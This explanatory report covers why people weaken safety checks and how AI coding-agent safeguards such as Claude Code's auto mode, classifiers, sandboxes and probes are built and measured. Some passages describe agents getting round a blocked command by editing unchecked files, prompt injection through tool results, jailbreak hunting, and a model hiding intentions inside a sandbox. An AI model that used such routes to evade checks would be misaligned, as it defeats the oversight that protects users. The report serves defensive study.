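From May to June 2026, Anthropic also took sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to have their data used this way. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

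These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the manual sessions probably involved more dangerous work. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when changing important production systems, and some do. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. If people do the riskiest work in manual mode, that mode will have more serious accidents even if they review every action well.

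The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it flagged in each mode. If both modes had the same number of sessions and 63 in each ended in serious harm, the modes would be equally safe. But if the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands attract attention, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

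In many "manual" sessions, a broad allow-rule may have let the harmful command through without anyone approving it. If so, the figures are a poor test of human judgement, but a fairer test of how switching modes would affect people as they actually work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but can't establish that it is.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the mode as a middle path for people who would otherwise skip all permissions. Anthropic's engineers wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. They said it was meant for people who skipped the prompts and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort.

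On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and people who paid by usage still had to opt in. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with the settings for US health-privacy law, as do runs launched by another program.

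Speed was one of the stated reasons for the move to auto mode. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes for merging, and Vorwerck writes that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. The 25% may partly reflect who chose to adopt auto mode, since teams already producing more code had more to gain from fewer prompts.

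The new default could be a better safeguard or a further retreat from human review, depending on how a user worked before. Users who had deliberately made bypass mode their default stayed in it, though they may have seen a one-time question about switching. The change automatically moved only users who had never set a default and so had been working in Manual mode. Some of them had broad allow-rules, which auto mode sets aside, so more of their commands are now checked. Others clicked yes to everything, and they also gain. But some read every prompt, and in March the engineers had called auto mode a regression for these users.

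If half of manual users were careful and caught 95% of harmful commands, while the other half caught 10%, they would catch about 53% overall. Auto mode caught 83% in Anthropic's test on real cases, so it would protect the average user much better. For the careful half, however, the share of harmful commands missed would more than triple, from 5% to 17%. Half is probably a generous estimate of how many users are careful, since 61% of even the careful code reviewers often wave some type of action through.

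On this evidence, the new default protects most users better than the prompts did, and the surveys by Wu and by Salerno support that conclusion without relying on Anthropic's own data. The default is weaker against commands whose effects are hidden. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that harm concealed in scripts got past each of six existing systems in at least 35% of cases. Auto mode was one of the six, though its classifier was running on another company's model. A careful person who opened the script might have done better, but few people will open it after approving requests all afternoon.

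Anthropic announced this change and explained its reasons, much as the European Union did when it removed a check from instant payments. Customers can dispute its figures and make Manual mode their default again. In the 25% of sessions that began in bypass mode, individual users had chosen that mode, with no comparable announcement that others could dispute.

People may also come to want the automated check itself removed. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a Codex customer reported that the reviewer accounted for far more of the month's activity than the models the team had chosen, and asked whether they could turn it off. Anthropic had also charged for its classifier's work, but stopped on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans the day it announced the new default.

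## How often it happens, and why it goes unnoticed

People often weaken safety checks in nearly every setting where somebody has looked, but no study gives a rate across industries. Averaging the existing figures would be meaningless because each is a share of something different. Anthropic can count how many of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which is a quarter of them, but most other industries have no such count.

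### The cases side by side

| What people weakened | Best figure | What it is a share of | How it was measured | Is speed a documented motive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' checks on clients' stock orders | 38%, or as little as 10% | US share trading in 2009 | Industry estimates | Yes |
| Safety devices on metalworking machines | 37% | Devices, bypassed permanently or at times | Average guess of 940 people | Partly: 43% of reasons given |
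| Safeguards on machines in all industries | 27% | Machines | Average guess of 839 people | Unclear |
| Whole software test runs | 0.45% | Commits, averaged over projects | Count in code histories | Yes, but most skips were harmless |
| Individual software tests | 0.8% | Commits in 15 Java systems | Count in code histories | Rarely: 5% of sampled cases |
| Claude Code's permission prompts | 25% | Interactive sessions | Anthropic's count | Yes, in a few interviews |
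| Close reading of agents' requests | 64% | Surveyed users of coding agents | Self-reports | Yes, in a few interviews |
| Chrome's online check for revoked certificates | Off by default | Chrome's secure connections | Google's own account | Yes, along with privacy and weak protection |
| Protection of number conversions on Ariane 5 | 3 of 7 | Variables at risk | Accident inquiry | Yes: the computer's workload limit |
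| Order checks at Knight, Goldman and Citigroup | 3 firms | No known total | Regulators' findings | No |
| Feed interlocks at Bayer's pesticide plant | 1 plant | No known total | Accident inquiry | Indirectly: a rushed start-up |
| Cloudflare's processor limit | 1 company | No known total | Company's report | Indirectly: lost while engineers were saving processor time |

The 37% and the 0.8% measure different things, so they don't show that machine operators are more reckless than programmers. The German figure is the share of devices that people always or sometimes bypass, while the software figure counts new decisions to disable a test and leaves out how long each test stays off. The two kinds of figure are connected by Little's law, a result from queueing theory, which says that the average number of bypasses in force equals the number people add each month times the average number of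 months each one lasts. A team that disables three tests a month and leaves each off for two years will have about 72 tests off at any time. Something similar happened in the 15 Java systems, where developers made roughly one disabling commit a month in each system, and an average of 83 tests per system were still off at the end.

The higher figures may also reflect which safety checks people chose to survey. Insurers survey factory interlocks because they suspect a problem, but they have no reason to survey the interlock on a microwave oven door, which rarely gets in the user's way.

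Speed is a documented motive in about half of the rows, but few sources separate the delay a check causes from its other annoyances. Naked access also spared traders the checks that blocked harmless orders. Google dropped a check that was both slow and nearly useless against a real attack. On factory machines, a better view of the work mattered at least as much as speed. Disabled tests give the clearest separation, with flaky tests outnumbering slow ones by nearly three to one. Ariane 5 is the purest case of saving computing time, because the limit on the computer's workload is the only recorded reason for leaving some conversions unprotected.

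### What accident reports leave out

Four of the rows come from accidents, which are a biased sample. When a firm removes a check and nothing goes wrong, nobody holds an inquiry, so the public record mostly contains removals that ended badly.

To find out whether removing a check is dangerous, an investigator needs to know how common the removal was at sites that had an accident and at similar sites that didn't. Suppose 60 of 100 accident sites had bypassed a certain check. If only 10% of the other sites had bypassed it, the odds of a bypass were 13.5 times as high at the accident sites (60/40 divided by 10/90), and the bypass looks very dangerous. If 60% of the other sites had also bypassed it, the odds were the same in both groups, and the bypass may have had nothing to do with the accidents. Accident reports usually give only the rate at accident sites.

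Among reported file problems with AI agents, 28% involved automatic approval, while 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The ratio is only about 1.2, but this is a rough comparison because the figures come from different samples.

Many bypasses probably exist at sites that have had no accidents. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike simply by obeying all of them. He wrote in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that after an accident, it will be easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice.

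People who remove a check have the opposite problem, because they often see no harm even when the check was worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 copies of the invented programming team each switch off their worthwhile check for 30 days. On average, 549 teams will see no harm, 329 will see one harmful action and 122 will see more than one. More than half of the teams will truthfully report that nothing happened, and there will be no accident reports to show that they were wrong to remove the check. An outsider who reads only about the remaining 451 will never hear of other teams that removed a worthless check and were right to do so.

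### Drift under pressure

Rasmussen's paper also gives one of the best-known explanations of why safety margins shrink. In his model, people can do a job in many ways, within three limits. The firm fails if the work costs too much, the staff can't keep up if it takes too much effort, and there is an accident if it becomes too careless. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods. People constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of gas molecules, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. Over time, the work drifts toward the limit where accidents happen.

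One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram of the accident includes decisions about the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, the number of passengers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Each decision-maker was trying to save money in one part of the business, and none could see how much the others had already reduced the safety margin.

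Extra layers of protection make the drift harder to notice. Suppose a hazard arises ten times a year, and three independent checks each miss 10% of hazards. One hazard in 1,000 gets past all three, which means one accident a century. If one department drops its check, the rate rises to one accident a decade. Its manager will probably see several years without an accident and feel vindicated. If the other two departments then drop theirs for the same reason, there will be ten accidents a year. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift in computer simulations, so the model is at least coherent, but a simulation can't show that real firms behave this way.

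The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and found reasons to accept it, until damage that would once have alarmed them seemed normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It doesn't require anyone to break a rule, and she found that the engineers had largely followed NASA's procedures.

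Erik Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* (2009) describes an efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. People seldom have time to be both quick and thorough, so they use shortcuts that nearly always work. Occasionally, the same shortcuts contribute to an accident.

The bypassing of factory interlocks fits Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts well. Operators had a documented reason to save time and effort, and German companies tolerated the bypass in 60% of cases. The allow-rules in Claude Code look like drift too, because they spread gradually as individual users saved a few clicks. Hollnagel's trade-off describes the developers who skim permission prompts, and probably the Citigroup trader who dismissed 646 warnings at once. Naked access fits only in part. Brokers faced the competitive pressure that Rasmussen describes, but they sold the service openly, and the regulator could see the danger and act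 before a disaster.

Several of the accidents don't fit the pattern of people gradually drifting toward a safety limit. Nobody at Knight knew the counter was broken, so nobody got used to it or gained anything from it. Ariane 5's builders made a single decision to leave three variables unprotected. Citigroup had a good reason to widen its price threshold in 2020, then left it unreviewed for two years. In Rasmussen's terms, the safety limit moved toward the people in these cases, because a program came back into use, a rocket flew a different path or a market calmed down. Goldman's case wasn't gradual either, since an employee lifted the circuit breakers in the course of one morning.

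### Could a theory of drift be wrong?

Anyone who works backwards from an accident can find small compromises that led to it, so a theory of drift risks explaining everything. Rasmussen's own paper is open to this objection. He wrote that if an extra safety measure had removed the cause of an accident, another cause would very likely have released it at another time, a claim that no single accident could contradict.

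If the theory also holds where there has been no accident, people should most often bypass the checks that hinder their work the most. In the newer German survey, three times as many respondents reported frequent or permanent bypassing of movable guards as of devices such as light barriers. Movable guards interrupt the work and the other devices mostly don't, so this result fits the theory, although light barriers are also harder to trick.

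Many bypasses remain after the pressure eases, which contradicts a simple version of the theory. German operators left most bypasses in place after the awkward task was over, and most of the Java tests that were still off no longer had a reason to be. Pressure explains fairly well why people remove checks, but inertia better explains why they don't restore them.

A theory of inevitable drift could not explain why some organisations work in extremely hazardous conditions for years with almost no errors. Rasmussen avoids this problem by including safety campaigns that push against the drift, but he thought they worked only while that pressure continued. A model with forces in both directions can fit any outcome unless somebody measures the forces beforehand, and none of these cases includes such a measurement. The theories are therefore good for identifying which checks are at risk, but much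 less reliable for establishing what caused a particular accident.

### Learning about rare dangers from experience

Experiments can directly test one part of the explanation, which is how people judge a danger they seldom meet. In the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing one to play for real money.

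One of the six problems closely resembles deciding whether to run a safety check. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who had read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned from the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience.

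Much of this comes from small samples. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. A person who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% risk has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss. In the study, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. When that event was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

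Seven button presses give the student about as much information as a month of 30,000 agent actions gives a team. The student can expect 0.7 losses in seven presses at a 10% loss rate, and the team can expect 0.6 harmful actions in a month at a rate of 1 in 50,000. The amount of information depends on how many bad events people can expect to see, and a very large number of safe actions adds little.

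Researchers disagree about whether small samples explain the whole effect. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that they do, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain why people give rare events too little weight. If small samples are the only problem, a log of everything the check has caught should correct it. But if people also discount the rare events they have seen, some will read the log and still switch the check off.

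A later experiment, reported in *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues, 2020), used a task closer to computer security. Participants ran a simulated system for 20 periods of ten trials. They could spend 10 points on an update that removed the risk of a security failure, which would lose them 100 points. The best strategy was to update at the first opportunity. Telling participants that automatic updates existed made them less likely to update by hand, though this effect disappeared with experience.

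The German factory study had two groups similar to the students'. Operators, who knew the machines from daily use, saw much less danger in a bypass than inspectors and safety specialists, who learn about accidents from many factories. This fits the experiments, although looking for danger is also part of a safety specialist's job. With coding agents, however, developers who had heard about security or privacy problems reported reviewing less carefully than those who had not, so learning about a danger from other people doesn't always make someone cautious.

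The experiments don't help explain Knight, whose staff didn't know there was a risk to judge, or Ariane 5, whose engineers relied on reasoning instead of experience.

### Near misses can reassure people or frighten them

Near misses can reinforce a false sense of safety. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure, and they argue that managers count such events as successes. In one of their experiments, participants received data on past failures in a space mission, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. As they had predicted, this group felt less at risk and made riskier choices.

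Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, did not find this effect when 160 participants played for money. Participants could buy or sell insurance against a loss on a roulette wheel with 18 fields, one of which caused a loss of 18 units, or €14.40. A near miss was a spin that stopped right next to the losing field. When people stated what the insurance was worth to them, a near miss made no significant difference. When they traded with one another in groups of eight, buyers offered about 0.26 units more after a near miss, on top of an average bid of around 2.2. They had become slightly more cautious, perhaps because they expected the others to react.

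The two results may be compatible. Everyone at the roulette wheel knew the odds, so they learned nothing new from a near miss. People who run a real system rarely know the odds and have to infer them from what happens. Heinrich and colleagues also mention a distinction from earlier research. An event that almost happened can make a system seem vulnerable, whereas one that could have happened but didn't can make it seem robust. If an agent tries to delete the wrong database and fails only because the password has expired, a developer could see the system as either vulnerable or robust. The developer's view probably depends largely on whether anyone describes the event to colleagues as a narrow escape.

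Current evidence suggests that near misses can encourage risk-taking, but it is too weak to say that they usually do. Even accidents may not be enough to make people careful, since some of the German machines with bypassed safety devices had already been involved in one.

### Canonical and Intel remove a check for speed

Removing a check is sometimes the right decision. Skipping a test run after fixing a typo in the documentation saves a few minutes and risks almost nothing. In 2025, Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, and the chip maker Intel made a harder decision about a protection against Spectre and gave their reasons.

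Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. Spectre, an attack published in 2018 alongside a related one called Meltdown, extracts secret data from the traces left by wrong guesses. Software makers responded with protections, called mitigations, that slowed computers down. One of these mitigations was in Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use an Intel graphics chip for general calculations.

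Canonical planned to switch off this mitigation in Ubuntu 25.10 by building the software with the setting `NEO_DISABLE_MITIGATIONS`. Fudzilla's *Canonical and Intel scrap GPU mitigations* (2025) reported that the mitigation had reduced performance by up to 20%. Other reports put the gain from removing it at up to 20%, which would let a 12-hour calculation finish in ten hours. The change affects only programs that use the chip through this runtime, so not every Ubuntu user will notice a difference.

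The companies mainly argued that Ubuntu's kernel, the core of the operating system, already protected against Spectre. In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, d is the share of harmful actions that the check catches. For a second layer of protection, d should include only the attacks that the first layer misses. If the kernel stops nearly all attacks, d is close to zero and the second layer isn't worth two hours of a 12-hour job. Intel was already distributing its own packages without the mitigation, according to Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations*. In Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with the decision because these attacks are hard to carry out and attackers have much easier methods.

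LinuxSecurity was warier of removing a layer of defence, even a redundant one. Rasmussen's model lends this view some support. A person who has removed the kernel's protection to gain speed may be relying on the graphics software, while Canonical relies on the kernel. Canonical and Intel anticipated part of this problem, and the Compute Runtime warns people who run a modified kernel without the Spectre protection, though the warning helps only if they read it. An undiscovered attack could also exist, and the fact that nobody knows of one is weak evidence that there is none.

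The reasoning was much the same as at Citigroup in 2021, where the business also asked to switch off checks that another system had performed. Citigroup's change accidentally disabled three other checks as well. Canonical and Intel named the protection they were removing and the one they would rely on instead, and both companies' security teams agreed to the change. Outsiders could dispute the argument, and users who disagreed knew which setting to change. But the companies' statement set no date for reviewing the decision, so any review would depend on someone reacting to a new attack on graphics chips.

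## Making agent checks cheap enough to keep

Canonical dropped a protection that had slowed some calculations by up to 20%, but Google has kept one that slows its services by an average of 0.30%. *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how Google added bounds checks to its existing programs, including parts of Search, Gmail and Maps. These checks block a kind of mistake that attackers often exploit. If a list has ten entries and a program asks for the eleventh, a bounds check stops it from reading or overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

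Keeping the slowdown that small took some work, and *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) also lists performance work among the things the change required. The compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, leaves out checks it can prove redundant. Engineers also removed one unnecessary check, which cut the average slowdown from 0.35% to 0.30%, and let a handful of speed-critical sections of code skip the checks after a review. By November 2024 the checks had uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and very few components were still opted out. A team has little reason to opt out over a third of a percent, though nobody knows how many would have done so if the slowdown had been 5% or 20%.

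Faster chips removed most of the reason to skip brokers' checks. Firefox could keep checking for revoked certificates because a local list made the check faster. But developers disabled flaky tests far more often than slow ones, so an agent check needs to be fast and also rarely block actions it should allow.

### Sorting actions by risk

The easiest way to reduce the overhead of checks is to skip them for actions that can do little harm. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, skips the check for file reads and for edits inside the project folder.

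*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what this sorting misses. It gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling "my stale job", in simulated environments where similar items belonged to other people. Of the 253 changes the agent attempted, 93 (37%) were file edits that never reached the classifier, and 51 of those went beyond what the user had authorised. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel a colleague's job, but the agent could get the same result by deleting the job from a file in the project folder, because nothing checked that edit.

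The test environments kept their lists of jobs and services inside the project folder, which is unusual, so the share of harmful edits is probably much lower in ordinary programming. But many projects contain settings files that a running system reloads automatically. The classifier could check those files while ordinary source code continues to skip it.

An action can also miss a check because of the route it takes. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can have an effect. A gateway between the agent and its tools covers requests that pass through it, but not connections that the agent's code opens directly. A check inside the agent's software covers each command as the agent issues it, but not what a background process does after the command finishes. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel covers nearly every route but records little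 about the content of an action, so it may show that a program sent data but not what the data was. The researchers ran only four of the 15 routes and worked out the rest from the designs.

### A fast filter followed by a slower check

Auto mode checks the remaining actions in two stages. First, a model reads the action and answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, the model reads the same text again, reasons about it in writing and makes the final decision. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the server can reuse nearly all the computation from the first stage.

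Anthropic's accounts of auto mode don't give the delay in seconds, so suppose the filter takes 0.3 seconds and the reasoning 5 seconds. The filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and harmful ones are too rare to affect the average:

0.3 + 0.085 × 5 ≈ 0.7 seconds

For 1,000 actions, this adds up to about 12 minutes, compared with 83 minutes if the model reasoned about every action. If sorting by risk leaves 400 actions to check, the total falls below five minutes. The delay grows when the work is riskier, averaging 1.8 seconds per action on a day when the filter flags 30% of actions.

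Anthropic measured what the second stage does to the error rates:

| | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it cannot catch harmful actions that the filter missed. In the tests on real actions, it released about 95% of the harmless actions the filter had flagged and about 11% of the harmful ones. This trade-off suits most users, because few would tolerate a check that blocks one harmless action in 12.

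In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

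### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could mislead the classifier, for example if the agent wrote that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the results of earlier commands, since these may include web pages or files containing an attacker's instructions. If the agent follows such instructions and tries to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can recognise without seeing the page that the user never asked for this.

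If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell without the explanations and results whether the agent looked it up or invented it. But when Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with them, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

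After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. According to Anthropic, the changes cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

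Even a well-informed classifier can't judge a command whose effects depend on a file it hasn't read, such as a script. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu and colleagues present Caper, a system that deals with this by running the command before deciding. It works in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command reads and changes and any connections it attempts.
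3. It gives a model a short report of these effects, along with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, the system restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The researchers tested it on 102 tasks with harm hidden in a script or program, and on 102 harmless versions with the same request and command. When the model read only the conversation, it let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the report of effects, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%.

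The model took about three seconds to decide in both cases, and the sandbox added half a second for each command it allowed. So when a slow model is already reading every command, showing it the effects reduces both kinds of error and adds little time. The total of almost four seconds is still about five times the average in the two-stage example. The method also can't undo effects outside the workspace, and the tests did not include an attacker who knew about the method and hid the harm until later.

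### Refusals that cost one retry

When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way instead of trying to get around the block. It interrupts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A false block therefore usually results in one retry by the agent.

The invented programming team lost two minutes to each false block. If the agent needs only ten seconds to find another way, the team would lose 40 seconds to four false blocks a day instead of eight minutes. With the strict filter alone, which makes 85 false blocks a day, it would lose 14 minutes instead of almost three hours. But those false blocks would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 checked actions, and the user would have to answer prompts again. With both stages, false blocks alone would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions.

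Some harmless actions have no alternative, so the user still has to step in when a check blocks one. Refusals are poor evidence that a check is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a refusal, and calls this a sign that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. All of Gusto's refusals could therefore be mistakes, and finding out would require reviewing the blocked commands.

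### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do without judging each action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewing agent handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox. These made up 720 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's example. If a review takes five seconds, the average delay is 0.36 seconds per action, although each review still requires running a reasoning model.

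The saving depends on letting the agent act inside the sandbox without review. If the agent deletes a file there, the user may be able to restore it from the project's history, but nobody reviews the deletion first. Wu and colleagues left Codex's reviewer out of their comparison because most of the harmful actions in their tests would never have been sent to it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox without the reviewer noticing.

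Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. When a sandbox blocks too much ordinary work, people may switch it off, as some Codex users did.

### Signals from inside the model

Developers can also save computing time by reusing work that the model has already done. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations instead of commands. They block attempts to get instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the company's Claude models. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules about what the models may discuss.

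*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that its classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, based on how much text they would process in 1,000 real exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 version adds about 1% when it protects Claude Opus 4.0.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare the designs that led to this reduction. They paid people to look for jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get around a model's safeguards, and counted the serious weaknesses they found:

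| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

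The third design shows why the first stage must use little compute. Its small classifier needs a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but it reads every exchange, while the larger one reads only about 10%. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it reads, the average across all exchanges is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so reducing the compute used by the second stage would hardly help.

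The fourth design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model produces text, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. The first stage therefore adds almost no computation, and the second runs on only 5.5% of the traffic. Average computation falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly one eighth of the previous figure, which matches the reduction they report.

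The cheapest design also had the lowest rate of weaknesses, but it may not be the strongest. If it were as weak as the first design, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. Still, the results suggest Anthropic cut the cost greatly without making the protection much worse. False refusals are harder to compare because Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system's rate of 0.38%, while the table starts from a later version with a rate of only 0.073%. The probe design also had a slightly higher rate than the design before it.

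Google has used the same approach. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 method for recognising objects in images, in which a first step that needed little computation rejected most candidates. According to the summary in *Exstill* (2026), Google's probe passed about 8% of traffic to a larger model, and the combination outperformed the larger model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The hardest part was getting a probe that worked on short texts to work on long ones, which matters for coding agents because their sessions can run for hours. But some checks on agents are still expensive. *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model for misalignment, at a significant computing cost.

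### Checking while the agent continues

A check adds no delay if it finishes while the agent is busy with something else. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a check took 1.57 seconds per step and the agent took 3.75 seconds, so running one after the other takes 5.32 seconds. But after the agent edits a file, the check can examine the edit while the agent decides what to do next, and the check will usually finish first. If it finds a problem, the system restores the old file and discards the agent's next decision, which wastes a few seconds. If the next step would send the file to another company, that step has to wait for the result.

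This works only for steps the system can undo, and something other than the agent should decide whether to undo them. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm. On a second set of tasks, 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no protection. The difference could be due to chance, but YoloFS didn't help there, partly because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

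Scanning what the agent reads also adds little delay. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes a small classifier that checks a tool's response for planted instructions before the agent reads it. The classifier took a median of 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless responses.

### Measured delays and what they leave out

Reported delays from other agent checks vary widely. *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per check and accounted for 7% of total task time. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a system that sends unsafe plans back for revision raised the average step time from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds and added up to 24 seconds. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that AGrail, which uses an agent as the checker, took about eight times as long as a single model trained for the job.

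These times depend heavily on the equipment. The *StepGuard* figures imply that a rival called TS-Guard takes about 0.9 seconds per check, but Wu and colleagues measured 3.9 seconds for it on their own system. Even within one study, the equipment can differ. Wu and colleagues timed several approvers on the same set of tasks, but ran Qwen3Guard and TS-Guard on their own graphics processor and used an online service for the other models. They also tested the approvers on the tasks with hidden harm, 71.6% of which ended in harm without any approval:

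| Approver | Median delay per check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE (mostly fixed rules) | Under 0.01 s | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.31 s | 67.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.64 s | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Caper (their own system) | 3.22 s, plus the sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| TS-Guard | 3.89 s | 94.1% | 8.8% |

Qwen3Guard made no false blocks on harmless tasks because it blocked nothing at all. It would look excellent if judged only by delay and false blocks. TS-Guard was the slowest check and did worse than having no check. It blocked 39% of all commands but stopped the harmful command in only 9% of the dangerous tasks.

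In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six checks on simulated household robots under attack. They had no system of their own to promote. AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, added practically no delay and wrongly stopped 3% of safe tasks, but let 80% of dangerous requests through. RoboSafe, which uses a language model to examine every movement, let only 7% through. But it took almost 23 seconds per task and stopped 91% of the safe ones, making it too slow and disruptive to keep switched on. A longer delay didn't guarantee better detection, since RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds and failed to intervene in 82% of the dangerous cases. Llama Guard, a single trained model that read only the request, took less than a second, missed 40% of dangerous requests and stopped 3% of safe tasks.

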